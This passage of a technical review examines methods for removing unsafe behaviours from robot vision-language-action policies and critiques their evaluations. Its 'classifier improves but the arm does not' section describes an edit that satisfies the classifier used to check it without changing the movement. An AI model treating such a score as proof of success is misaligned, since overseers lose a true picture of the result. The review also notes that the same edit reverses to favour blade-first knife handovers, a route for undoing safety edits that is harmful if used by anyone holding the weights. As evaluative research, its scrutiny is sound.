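The retain loss is cross-entropy on the retain set plus a KL penalty for departing from the original policy's predictions there. The forget loss is cross-entropy on the forget set, with a minus sign that makes this term plain gradient ascent. The mismatch loss is the KL divergence of the edited policy from the original on the forget set, also with a minus sign, so training pushes the two policies apart. The feature loss measures how far the encoder's and projector's late activations have moved from their original values on examples that should stay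 the same.

Ranjan and Polyzou added the mismatch term to prevent shallow forgetting, but its form suits text better than movement. If the edited policy put all its probability on one token, the divergence would be −log p, where p is the probability the original policy gave that token. This is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. The term therefore rewards the movements to which the original policy assigned the lowest probability in that scene. OpenVLA's bins keep each command within its normal range, but an implausible movement within that range can still be unsafe.

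The forget and mismatch terms can both grow without limit, so VLA-Forget has the same main weakness as gradient ascent. It limits the damage with the retain terms, small adapters, a cap on the size of each gradient, and early stopping. When Ranjan and Polyzou turned off early stopping, task success fell from 78 to 66 percent.

### Near misses and conflicting gradients

Ranjan and Polyzou build the boundary set of near misses by retrieving, for each forget example, the examples outside the forget set that look most similar or have the most similar instructions. If the forget set contained blade-first knife handovers, the retrieved examples might show the robot passing a spoon or laying a knife on a board.

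In the formulas, the boundary set appears only in the feature loss, which compares activations in the encoder and projector. These come before the backbone and are frozen when training reaches it, so the feature loss is constant and the boundary set has no effect. From then on, only the retain loss protects the near misses, and only if the retain set includes them. This matters because the backbone edits change the policy's behaviour most.

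The retain and forget objectives often require opposite changes to the same weights. PCGrad, a technique from multi-task learning, removes part of the conflict. When two gradients g_i and g_j have a negative dot product, it replaces the first with

g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j,

which removes the component that opposes g_j. It then does the same for g_j against the original g_i, and adds the results.

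For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the retain objective would change them by (1, 0) and the forget objective by (−2, 2). Adding these changes gives (−1, 2), which moves the first weight the wrong way for the retained skills. PCGrad turns the forget change into (0, 2) and the retain change into (0.5, 0.5), for a total of (0.5, 2.5). To a first approximation, that step serves both objectives. PCGrad doesn't guarantee this with three gradients, as in VLA-Forget, and a gradient from a small batch may not represent all the skills worth keeping. It still seems to help, since task success was 78 percent with PCGrad and 73 percent without it, with the same rate of violations.

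### Training in three stages

The first stage of VLA-Forget trains LoRA adapters on the selected late encoder layers to weaken the visual cue. The second freezes those and trains adapters on the projector to break the link between the visual input and the words that lead to the action. The third trains adapters on the selected upper layers of the backbone and, optionally, the vectors for the action tokens. If the policy still predicts the forbidden actions too well after a round of backbone training, the method adds the layer with the next highest score and continues.

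The adapters have rank 16, so each one changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices whose inner dimension is 16. When Ranjan and Polyzou trained all three parts at once instead of in stages, success fell from 78 to 74 percent and violations rose from 5 to 6 percent.

### Results on OpenVLA and π0-FAST

Ranjan and Polyzou tested the method on OpenVLA and on π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Their main data came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings that was also used to train OpenVLA. They assigned each recording as a whole to either the forget set or the retain set. Their comparison included gradient ascent, NPO and two methods from image models, SSD and SalUn. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, while SalUn retrains only such weights.

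| Method | OpenVLA: task success | OpenVLA: safety violations | π0-FAST: task success | π0-FAST: safety violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 68% | 17% | 65% | 18% |
| SalUn | 71% | 12% | 68% | 13% |
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 38% | 6% |
| NPO | 74% | 8% | 72% | 9% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 75% | 6% |

The pattern was the same on recordings of PushT, the task with the T-shaped block. VLA-Forget reached 69 percent success with 4 percent violations, NPO reached 65 percent success with 7 percent violations, and gradient ascent reached 22 percent success with 3 percent violations.

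Gradient ascent's low violation rate has to be read together with the other column, because a policy that can do very little also violates few rules.

VLA-Forget's lead over NPO is modest but probably real. Ranjan and Polyzou give a typical standard deviation of 1 to 3 points over five training runs, so a 4-point gap is about two to six standard errors. Their sensitivity tests also support the lead. At a lower learning rate, VLA-Forget matched NPO's 8 percent violation rate and succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for NPO. But they report no similar search for better NPO settings.

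The paper's instructions for reproducing the results are inconsistent. The list of settings gives an unlearning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but according to the sensitivity tests, the main result used 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the listed rate, success was 71 percent, below NPO's.

The results tables also have no row for the unedited policy or a retrained reference, so readers cannot tell how much skill was lost in the edit. One measure suggests a considerable loss. On the retain set, the share of action tokens that OpenVLA predicted exactly fell by 21 points after VLA-Forget and by 23 after NPO. The damage to movement may be smaller than this suggests, because a token that is off by one bin counts as an error. For the same reason, the 88-point fall on the forget set may overstate how much the forbidden movements changed.

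### Whether all three parts need editing

Ranjan and Polyzou conclude that unwanted behaviour is distributed across the network and that editing one part is often not enough. They base this on an ablation on OpenVLA and Open X-Embodiment, in which they applied the method to only some parts of the network.

| Parts edited | Task success | Safety violations | Accuracy lost on forget set | Accuracy lost on retain set |
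| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder | 65% | 12% | 80 points | 27 points |
| Projector | 75% | 15% | 75 points | 22 points |
| Backbone | 74% | 8% | 85 points | 23 points |
| Encoder and projector | 72% | 10% | 84 points | 24 points |
| Encoder and backbone | 70% | 6% | 89 points | 25 points |
| Projector and backbone | 77% | 6% | 86 points | 22 points |
| All three | 78% | 5% | 88 points | 21 points |

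Editing only the projector and backbone gives 77 and 6 percent, within the stated variation of the full method's 78 and 5, so the ablation gives no good evidence that the encoder stage helps. Used alone, that stage causes the largest loss of task success. Ranjan and Polyzou say they included it mainly to reduce the policy's reliance on visual triggers, but none of their six measures tests whether the encoder still represents the forbidden object.

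Editing only the backbone gives nearly the same results as NPO, with identical figures for success, violations and accuracy lost on the retain set. Most of VLA-Forget's advantage over NPO therefore seems to come from also editing the projector. This result is narrower than the claim that behaviour is spread across all three parts.

Editing two parts of a model can block a behaviour more effectively than editing one, wherever the behaviour is stored. So even a clear benefit from editing several parts wouldn't show where it is stored.

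### What the scores measure

It is unclear how Ranjan and Polyzou measured task success on Open X-Embodiment, which contains recordings. A policy cannot perform a rollout inside a recording, because the recorded images don't change when the policy moves differently from the demonstrator. Ranjan and Polyzou define success as the share of rollouts that meet a benchmark's completion criterion, but they name no simulator or robot for this dataset. If they compared predicted actions with recorded ones, their figures measure prediction accuracy rather than task success. Cowling's experiments showed that prediction accuracy can be a very misleading measure of a policy.

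Their main forgetting score is also hard to interpret. They define it as the average cross-entropy on the forget set and report 93 for VLA-Forget. A cross-entropy of 93 would mean the policy gave the forbidden tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. They must have rescaled the number, but the definition includes no scaling.

The forgotten behaviours were much milder than the hazards that motivate the method. The listed targets are a blue object in a coloured-object benchmark and, in PushT, a group of examples marked by a prompt. Ranjan and Polyzou themselves added the instructions to the PushT recordings, which all show the same basic task, so a policy could pass that test by responding badly to one phrase while keeping the skill. They also include illustrations of a robot that moves towards a person's hand before the edit and leaves it alone afterwards, but this behaviour is not among the listed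 forget targets.

They ran no relearning test. They also leave to future work the question of whether VLA-Forget removes knowledge or only suppresses its expression.

### Rounding the weights

Robots often run on small computers, so developers may quantize a policy (store its weights at lower precision). Rounding the weights can erase the small changes that unlearning made, as researchers have found with language models. Ranjan and Polyzou tested this on OpenVLA at 8 and 4 bits. The table shows their rescaled forgetting score, where higher values mean more forgetting.

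| Method | Forgetting score: original, 8-bit, 4-bit | Safety violations: original, 8-bit, 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 78, 76, 72 | 17%, 19%, 23% |
| SalUn | 89, 87, 78 | 12%, 8%, 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 93, 82, 80 | 5%, 12%, 16% |
| NPO | 90, 85, 82 | 8%, 10%, 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 93, 91, 88 | 5%, 6%, 8% |

VLA-Forget held up best overall. Its violation rate matched gradient ascent's at full precision but was half of gradient ascent's at 4 bits. The abstract's claim of 55 percent less recovery appears to compare it with SalUn, whose forgetting score fell by 11 points, while VLA-Forget's fell by 5. The reduction is 38 percent compared with NPO and 17 percent compared with SSD.

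SalUn's violations fell after rounding, even though its forgetting score also fell. The rounded policy may have become less capable overall. The table doesn't report task success at lower precision, so this explanation can't be checked for SalUn or VLA-Forget.

### Evidence from vision-language models

The encoder stage may be worth having despite the weak ablation if editing the language part of a vision-language model leaves its visual knowledge in place. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The paper's method, HFRU, changes only the image encoder. The first stage pairs pictures of the animal to be forgotten with captions that name a different one, such as a picture of a dog with a description of a rabbit. In the second stage, the model writes several captions for each picture, losing reward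 for naming the animal to be forgotten and gaining reward for using a broader correct word, such as "animal".

Another experiment tested whether a model could be made to forget three public figures while still recognising seven others. After NPO, the model failed to name the forgotten people in 98.7 percent of its answers to open questions. But when asked whether the person in the picture was, for example, Alex Ferguson, it still said yes 98.7 percent of the time, the same as before the edit. After HFRU, it said yes for the forgotten people only 3.7 percent of the time and for the retained people 99.3 percent of the time.

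The NPO result is weaker evidence than it looks. The yes-or-no test always asks about the person who is actually in the picture, so a model that always answers yes would get the same score as one that recognises everybody. NPO had also damaged the model so badly that it named the retained people in only 3.7 percent of open answers. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison by several of the same researchers, applied NPO to the same base model and found that the resulting model almost never answered yes, for forgotten or retained people. Both NPO results may reflect a damaged model's default answer more than what it recognises.

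NPO didn't test editing language alone either, because Jia and colleagues let it change both the encoder and the language part. Their comparison of HFRU with a version that trains the whole model is more informative. Forgetting on yes-or-no questions fell sharply when the language part could also change. Training seems to have changed which words come out instead, because that was easier. *MMUnlearner* (2025) gives an example of a similar problem. After gradient ascent or NPO, a model still gave the right profession for a person in a picture, which it should have forgotten, but got the person's birth year wrong in a text question that it should have answered correctly.

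Editing only the encoder does not guarantee forgetting either. Lin and colleagues tested RAZOR, an earlier encoder-editing method by Ranjan, Polyzou and others that also selects layers by ratio. It scored 94 percent for forgetting on open questions but only 7 percent on yes-or-no questions.

Removing a visual concept from an encoder can also make a robot dangerous. After HFRU's first stage alone, the model confidently named the wrong animal in 29 percent of its captions for forgotten animals, and the wrong person in 87 percent of its answers about forgotten faces. The second stage almost eliminated these errors. If a similar edit made a policy mistake a knife for a spoon, the robot might hand it to someone without accounting for the blade. A policy needs to recognise a knife to handle it safely, so removing a dangerous behaviour may require leaving the visual concept intact.

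Unlearning can also make the projector numerically unstable, as Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) found in *SineProject*. They measured the condition number of the projector's Jacobian, the table of how each output changes with each weight. The condition number is the ratio between the output's strongest and weakest responses to weight changes of the same size, so a large value means that some small changes affect the output far more than others. When they applied a standard unlearning method to LLaVA, a vision-language model, the condition number for the projector's second layer rose above a million. The match between image and text vectors also weakened, and the model refused many harmless questions.

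Their remedy freezes the projector's weights W and trains an addition that cannot grow large:

W + sin(ΔW)

Since a sine always lies between −1 and 1, no single weight can move by more than 1. This kept the condition number below a thousand. Stability improved more than a thousandfold, but refusals of harmless questions on the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 30.3 to 25.8 percent, so most of the unnecessary refusals must have another cause.

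VLA-Forget shows no obvious sign of this instability. Editing only the projector preserved retained skills better than editing only the encoder or backbone. Its feature loss may help by keeping the projector's output close to the original on retained examples. When Ranjan and Polyzou removed that loss from the full method, task success fell to 69 percent.

### Goals and movements in different parts

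Experiments that change activations while the robot moves give more direct evidence about where VLAs store behaviour. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. When they overwrote only the last two layers of π0.5's action expert, the arm followed the recorded task's path instead of the requested one in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. A random change of the same size had no such effect. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording, and in all 50 trials the arm went to where the object had been.

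These results suggest that the action expert holds something close to a stored movement to a fixed place. The vision-language part seems to choose the goal. In SmolVLA, inserting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting them into the vision-language part mostly made the arm stall. In four of the five VLAs, editing activations at the positions where the instruction would normally be could also make the policy choose a task without an instruction.

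The scene alone can also determine what a policy does. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 percent of trials on a set of LIBERO tasks where the visible objects make the goal clear, but in only 12 percent on a set where the same scene allows several goals. An edit that only changes a policy's response to "hand over the knife" may therefore fail when a knife and an outstretched hand are enough to start the movement. A simple test with an empty instruction would expose this failure.

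OpenVLA and π0-FAST both generate movements with the backbone, so VLA-Forget's third stage can change the choice of goal and the movement together. The method has no stage for a separate action expert like the one in π0.5. If applied to π0.5 unchanged, it might stop the policy from choosing a blade-first handover but leave its ability to perform one intact.

Adding a fourth stage may not be easy. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into many separate features, and switched off one feature at a time. This had no effect on 28 to 92 percent of concept-task pairs, depending on the model, which suggests that other features carried the same information. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, switching off a single feature cut a task's success rate by 50 percentage points or more for at least 40 percent of the features tested on that task.

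## Replacing an unsafe behaviour with a safe one

A language model trained to forget a dangerous answer can write "I can't help with that", which is harmless in any conversation. A robot policy has no command that is always safe, because safety depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. Two methods from 2026 therefore train the policy towards a specific target. MoRE steers it towards a safer way of doing the same task, and SOUL strengthens internal features that accompany success. Reinforcement learning methods use rewards and penalties to choose which actions replace the unwanted ones.

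### Why a robot cannot simply refuse

OpenVLA chooses each action from 256⁷ (about 72 quadrillion) possible combinations of seven tokens. The forget loss makes one bad combination less likely by raising the model's error on it, but does not distinguish between the others, some of which may be worse.

Lee and colleagues saw this happen with state hallucination, a fault in which the robot acts as though it has grasped an object when it has not. They recorded failures of this kind and used gradient ascent to make OpenVLA less likely to repeat the recorded actions. The fault became more common, and the gripper closed on empty air in 84 percent of rollouts after the edit, up from 70 percent before. The robot did stop opening an empty gripper at the destination, which it had done in 16 percent of rollouts, but it never completed the task. A developer who tracked only that symptom would have wrongly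 concluded that the edit had fixed the fault. Gradient ascent also replaced one mistake with another in the cup trials of Li and colleagues. The original π0.5 policy typically toppled the cup, while the edited one typically set it down beside the target.

Holding still is the closest a robot can come to refusing, and it is usually safe if the arm is empty and at rest. Stopping halfway through a task may leave a blade pointing at someone's hand, or a tilted jug still pouring. Going limp can be worse, because the robot may drop what it is carrying. In Liu and colleagues' tests, edited policies that took over partway through a forbidden task caused more incidents than the unedited policy.

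A safe response has to fit the situation. The robot might need to lower a knife to the table or turn a jug upright, and it has to learn these skills from examples, like any others.

### How MoRE redirects a policy

Sometimes the policy has already learned a safe alternative. A robot trained on both kinds of handover can pass a knife handle first or blade first, so a developer only needs to change which mode it chooses. Wang and colleagues call this "behaviour uncloning", and their method is MoRE (mode redirection).

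The developer starts with recordings labelled by mode and a set S of acceptable modes. Each recording needs only one label, which applies to every instant in it. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict the mode from signals the original policy produces. For Diffusion Policy, the classifier receives the observation and the action chunk the policy predicts. For π0.5, it receives the average of the activations in the last layer of the vision-language part, just before the action expert, as a vector of 2,048 numbers.

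Next, the developer freezes the classifier and trains the policy. At each step, the policy processes a recorded instant x from an unwanted mode, and the classifier computes a probability q for each mode from the policy's current signals r_θ(x). The redirect loss is

L_redirect = −log Σ_{m in S} q(m | r_θ(x)),

the negative logarithm of the total probability of the acceptable modes. The classifier cannot change, so the only way to lower this loss is to alter the policy's weights until its signals look like those of an acceptable mode. This is what Wang and colleagues mean by distilling the classifier's signal into the weights.

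The redirect loss cannot fall below zero, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, and its gradient shrinks as training succeeds. If the classifier gives "handle first" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 and the gradient on that mode's score has a size of 0.4. At a probability of 0.95, the loss and the size of the gradient are both 0.05.

Early in a handover, the two modes look alike, and a small change can still determine which one follows. Once the gripper has closed on the handle, the robot can no longer offer the handle, and pushing the policy towards the other mode mostly spoils the movement. MoRE therefore applies the redirect loss only at instants when the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below 0.5. In a task with two modes, the safe mode must then have a probability above 0.5, so redirection reinforces the mode that is already more likely. More instants can qualify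 as the policy's signals change.

In a simulated pushing task with two modes, the success rate was 80.7 percent with this gate and 72.7 percent without it. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 gave almost the same result as 0.5.

The full objective adds a retain loss:

L_MoRE = E_desired[L_BC] + γ · E_gated[L_redirect]

Here L_BC is the policy's original imitation loss. The first average covers instants from acceptable modes, and the second covers the unwanted instants that pass the gate. The weight γ is only 0.002 or 0.005. MoRE never applies the imitation loss to recordings of the unwanted mode, because that would pull the policy back towards it.

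Both terms are necessary, at least on the four-legged robot Wang and colleagues used to test each one alone. The robot could reach its goal by a left or a right route. With the retain loss alone, it always arrived but took the requested route only 49 percent of the time, about as often as before. With the redirect loss alone, it arrived in 53 percent of rollouts. With both, it arrived by the requested route in 84.3 percent of rollouts.

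Editing takes fewer than 500 training steps. The developer then discards the classifier, and the policy runs at its original speed. DynaGuide, which steers Diffusion Policy while it runs instead of changing its weights, made the policy 8.5 times slower in the same experiments.

### Simulated tasks and filtered retraining

Wang and colleagues count a rollout as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable mode. They also report how often it completes the task in any mode. The difference between these rates is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task in an unwanted mode, which is the more relevant figure for safety. The table gives both rates for the four simulated tasks with Diffusion Policy, averaged over edits that each make a different mode the target.

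| Task | Success: original, MoRE, retrained | Completed in an unwanted mode: original, MoRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T (two routes) | 50.0%, 98.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 0.4% |
| Push-Wall (two routes) | 37.0%, 80.7%, 78.0% | 37.0%, 0% |
| Push-Pillars (four routes) | 21.5%, 72.3%, 72.5% | 64.5%, 8.4% |
| Quadruped (two routes) | 50.0%, 84.3%, 100% | 50.0%, 0.4% |

Success rises by an average of 44 percentage points across these four simulated rows, although the paper's abstract gives that figure as the average for all eight tasks, four simulated and four on a real arm. Most of the gain is a change of route rather than an improvement in skill, because an original policy that completes every task but picks each of two routes half the time scores 50 percent by definition.

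The original four-legged robot always reached its goal, but the edited one failed to do so in about 15 percent of rollouts. The two columns on the right exclude these failures, even though a failed attempt can also be dangerous, such as when a robot starts to hand over a knife blade first and then drops it.

Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. When one particular route in Push-Pillars was the target, the edited policy completed 98.7 percent of rollouts but used the right route in only 70.7 percent. More than a quarter of the rollouts therefore completed the task using a mode the edit was supposed to remove.

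MoRE came close to the retrained reference policies on Push-T but fell well short of them on the four-legged robot. The reference policies were trained only on demonstrations of the acceptable mode. On Push-Wall, MoRE scored 2.7 points higher, but the retrained policies were tested on only 50 rollouts per target, so the difference could easily be chance. Retraining did not remove unwanted modes perfectly either, as the retrained policies completed 2.5 percent of Push-Pillars rollouts by a route absent from their demonstrations.

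Wang and colleagues also tried contrastive preference learning, which updates a policy from sets of good and bad recordings. It reached 90.3 percent success on Push-T but only 50 to 68 percent on the other tasks, and it often reduced the completion rate. MoRE's more specific training signal seems to help, although the competing methods ran with their published default settings.

A developer may not have the original demonstrations. For Push-T, Wang and colleagues ran the mixed policy, labelled 100 of its rollouts by route and used those for the edit. Success rose from 48 to 88 percent, about ten points less than with demonstrations. This method is useful for a company that bought its policy, but it works best when the unwanted mode is common. If a robot passed knives blade first once in 100 handovers, collecting 50 examples would take about 5,000 handovers.

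### Redirecting a large model and a real arm

π0.5 proved harder to redirect than Diffusion Policy. On Push-Wall, MoRE raised its success from 41 to 72 percent, but it still completed 7 percent of rollouts by the unwanted route, compared with none for the edited Diffusion Policy. On Push-Pillars with one permitted route, the edited π0.5 succeeded in 59 percent of rollouts and completed another 28 percent by a forbidden route. Retraining on filtered data gave 80.5 and 2 percent.

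The edit worked better when more routes were permitted. With two of the four permitted, success rose from 41 to 70.3 percent, close to the 72.3 percent achieved by retraining, but 17.7 percent of rollouts still ended by a forbidden route.

The policies differed in a similar way in the real-arm trials. Wang and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations of each mode. The tasks were placing a knife, placing a bottle and moving a block around an obstacle. With Diffusion Policy, the arm succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of rollouts, depending on the task and target, and every successful rollout used a permitted mode.

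The knife handover test used π0.5. After the model was edited to offer the handle first, the robot did so in 60 percent of 20 rollouts and completed a handover of either kind in 75 percent. That means 12 handovers were handle first, 3 were blade first and 5 attempts failed, so one in five completed handovers was still blade first. With so few trials, the true rate of blade-first handovers could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent of attempts, and even 3 percent would be far too high for a kitchen.

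Wang and colleagues also ran the edit in reverse, with blade first as the target, and the robot presented the blade in 16 of 20 rollouts. The method does not distinguish safe targets from unsafe ones, and it worked at least as well for the dangerous choice.

They describe MoRE as a way to control modes rather than a certified safety layer. It needs reliable labels and a classifier that can detect the mode before the robot commits to it. They tested the separate loss terms on the four-legged robot, so it is also uncertain how much redirection contributed to the knife result. In Li and colleagues' cup trials, ordinary fine-tuning on clean demonstrations was enough to repair π0.5.

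### When the classifier improves but the arm does not

Because MoRE trains the policy against a classifier, the policy can satisfy the classifier without changing its movements. *Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, a page of working notes released with preliminary knife-passing versions of π0.5, records such a case. The developers edited the policies with code from the behaviour uncloning project. One type of edit followed the published method in using a 0.5 gate and a classifier that received only the vision-language part's activations. The classifier's probability for the target mode rose to 0.998, but the predicted actions moved by at most 7 percent of the distance between the two modes.

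Judging by the notes, training pushed the activations to wherever the classifier's score was highest, while the action expert still turned them into the original movements. The score was also a poor test because the developers had used the same classifier to make the edit and to evaluate it. They concluded that only rollouts on the real robot could show whether the edit had worked.

These were early versions, and the published handover result shows that a similar edit can change what the arm does. But the notes may explain why MoRE is less thorough on π0.5. With Diffusion Policy, the classifier receives the predicted action, so the redirect loss acts directly on the movement, whereas with π0.5 the loss acts on an earlier stage, which may or may not change the movement.

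### SOUL and the imaginary grasp

SOUL (sparse feature policy unlearning) deals with a different unwanted behaviour, state hallucination, which Lee and colleagues divide into three events. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes without touching the object. In a transport hallucination, the robot then moves the empty gripper towards the destination. In a place hallucination, it opens the gripper there. If the gripper touches the object but slips, this does not count as a grasp hallucination.

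They sorted rollouts into clean successes, failures with a hallucination and failures without one. Before the hallucinated grasps, the policy placed less attention on the gripper and the target object, and more on the background, than in clean successes. This suggested that the fault might have a recognisable internal signature.

To find it, they trained sparse autoencoders on activations from several layers of the policy's language backbone, at the positions that carry image information. Each autoencoder describes an activation with 4,096 features, of which only 100 may be active at once. Lee and colleagues averaged each feature over a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and recorded its peak during each rollout. They then averaged the peaks for each outcome. Write H for a feature's average peak in failures with hallucination, N for failures without it, and C for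 clean successes. Two scores measure what the feature is associated with:

hallucination score = H − (C + N)/2

success score = C − (H + N)/2

To choose features to suppress, they take the hallucination score, add H − N and subtract the success score. The total simplifies to

forget score = 2.5H − 1.5C − N.

Subtracting N helps exclude features that accompany failure in general. For example, a hypothetical feature with H = 4, C = 1 and N = 1 scores 7.5, but it would score only 4.5 if it were just as active in other failures (N = 4). Lee and colleagues selected the five combinations of feature and region with the highest forget scores, and another five with the highest success scores.

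The training that follows changes a LoRA adapter and keeps the autoencoder fixed. With z for the activation of a selected feature, the loss is

L_SOUL = E_failures[average of z² over forget features] − λ · E_successes[average of z over retain features].

The first term shrinks the hallucination features in rollouts where the fault occurred. The second strengthens the success features in clean rollouts. Neither term includes actions, so SOUL specifies a replacement only indirectly. It depends on the success features helping to cause good movements, not just accompanying them. By itself, the second term has no minimum, because larger activations always lower it.

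| Policy and benchmark | Method | Rollouts with hallucination | Task success | Success without hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| | SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

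SOUL cut hallucinations by roughly 40 percent and raised success on both LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting and background of simulated tasks, and RoboCasa, which simulates kitchens. The edit also broke some working behaviour, as about 89 percent of what had gone well before still did afterwards. On a real Franka arm, across 50 rollouts split between the two models, success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with hallucination fell by 22.

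When Lee and colleagues chose features using image regions, hallucinations fell to 33.5 percent on average across the two simulated settings, compared with 45.8 percent when they used activations pooled over the whole image. Removing the retain term made little difference, so most of the improvement came from suppressing a few features. Without the term, overall success fell from 56.2 to 55.2 percent, and success without hallucination fell from 52.2 to 48.3 percent.

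SOUL was compared with only one other unlearning method, gradient ascent, which is easy to outperform. Fine-tuning on the same clean rollouts would have been a more informative comparison, since SOUL needs those rollouts anyway.

SOUL's success is weak evidence that its method would work on dangerous skills. State hallucination, in which the robot acts as if it were carrying an object, is a fault, and the robot does its job better once the fault is removed. The policy already has the right behaviour for the same situation, which may be why suppression alone worked so well. In a blade-first handover, by contrast, the robot performs the task competently. It sees the knife, grasps it firmly and delivers it, so the features behind this behaviour probably overlap heavily with those behind a safe handover. A developer could relabel the rollouts and compute the same scores for the two handover modes,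 but safe handovers might also need the highest-scoring features.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, so unlike imitation, it provides a measure of how bad an action is. Its central quantity is the value function Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Ye and colleagues introduced reinforcement unlearning for agents that learn by acting in an environment. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as poisoning, in which the developer changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions so that the agent performs badly in the environment it is meant to forget. This requires control over the environment during training, which a developer working from fixed recordings does not have.

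TrajDeleter works from recordings. Its forgetting phase changes the policy to maximise

E_R[Q(s, π(s))] − λ · E_F[Q(s, π(s))],

where R is the retain set and F the forget set. The agent learns to choose valuable actions in states from the retained recordings and poor ones in states from the forgotten recordings. These opposing aims can make training unstable, so a convergence phase follows. It uses only the retain set and brings the new value function back towards the original one there.

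Gong and colleagues tested this method with six learning algorithms on three simulated walking and running robots. The method took about 1.5 percent of the time needed for retraining, and the edited agents' total reward differed from that of retrained agents by an average of 0.9 to 2.2 percent, depending on the robot. By the paper's own test, the agents had forgotten 90.5 to 99.5 percent of the targeted recordings.

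That test counts a recording as forgotten if the edited agent's value estimates for it differ enough from those of agents known to have trained on it. An agent can pass without resembling one that never saw the recording. For example, it might behave far worse in the recorded states than an agent retrained without the recording.

TrajDeleter suits safety poorly because it teaches an agent to act badly in the states to be forgotten. If the reward already penalises injuries, an agent that minimises value in those states will favour actions that cause injuries. The convergence phase does not correct this, since it never uses those states. TrajDeleter also needs a value function, which policies trained by imitation, such as ACT and Diffusion Policy, do not have.

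Constrained training uses a separate measure of harm. SafeVLA, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)* explains, fine-tunes a VLA to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping each type of safety cost within a budget:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_{j,t}] ≤ d_j for every j.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_{j,t} is the cost of type j, d_j is its budget, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. SafeVLA also defines unsafe events and provokes them in training, so that the policy experiences situations it needs to handle. It uses no forget set. The policy learns what to do instead of the unsafe behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards and costs.

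However, the budget applies to an average. If each collision counts as 1 against a budget of 0.02 per episode, then, ignoring the discount, a policy that collides 20 times in 1,000 episodes satisfies the constraint. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and enforces no boundary while the robot runs. It proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints during operation. Such a layer can protect people around a robot, but it leaves the unsafe skill in the weights.

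*ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the protection in training but changes how the policy weighs reward against safety cost. It learns to estimate the region of states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. The policy learns to pursue the task inside that region and to recover when it nears the edge. A vision-language model scores the images for safety, so people don't have to label every step. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced total safety cost by an average of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. It comes closer than MoRE or SOUL to supplying the missing refusal because the policy learns a specific response to danger, although that response depends on the scoring model recognising the danger first.

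### Ability or preference

MoRE changes which mode a policy chooses, but its design suggests that the policy can still perform the other mode. The gate leaves out most instants after the robot has committed to a mode, so the redirect loss barely applies to the later part of the movement. In π0.5, the classifier takes its input from before the action expert, so the redirect loss cannot change the expert's weights. Only the retain loss trains them, and it does not penalise the blade-first movement. This matters because Grant and colleagues found signs of stored movements in the expert.

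Li and colleagues audited a similar redirect edit on ACT and found direct evidence that part of the removed behaviour remained. The edited model still fitted the final part of the removed demonstrations almost as closely as it had before the edit.

The retain loss might gradually erase the unused movement over a long training run, but MoRE's edits take fewer than 500 training steps. An evaluator could check how much of the movement survives by starting the robot with the knife already gripped for a blade-first handover and letting the edited policy finish. The evaluator could also fine-tune the policy on a few blade-first demonstrations and count how many it needs to relearn the handover. Wang and colleagues report neither test for MoRE, and Lee and colleagues report no relearning test for SOUL.

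A reliable change of preference could be enough for a household that uses the robot as delivered, if blade-first handovers became much rarer than 3 in 20. It offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because they could run MoRE with the labels reversed, as Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues started from the mixed policy, so their result does not show how many more steps it would take to reverse the handle-first version.

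## Comparing an edited policy with one never trained on the unsafe demonstrations

A developer who removes unsafe demonstrations from a policy can compare the result with the retrained reference, a policy trained without them. Li and colleagues made this comparison in an August 2026 audit of ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5. They found that an edit can correct a robot's behavior and still leave clear signs that the policy was trained on the removed demonstrations. An edit can also hide some of those signs while moving the robot's actions further from the reference.

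### The cup-placing experiment

The main experiment used 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 100 of them, the person steering the arm set the cup down correctly. In the other 30, the person released it slightly off the correct point, which toppled the target. These wrong releases were consistent and plausible, so a policy can learn them as a behaviour mode.

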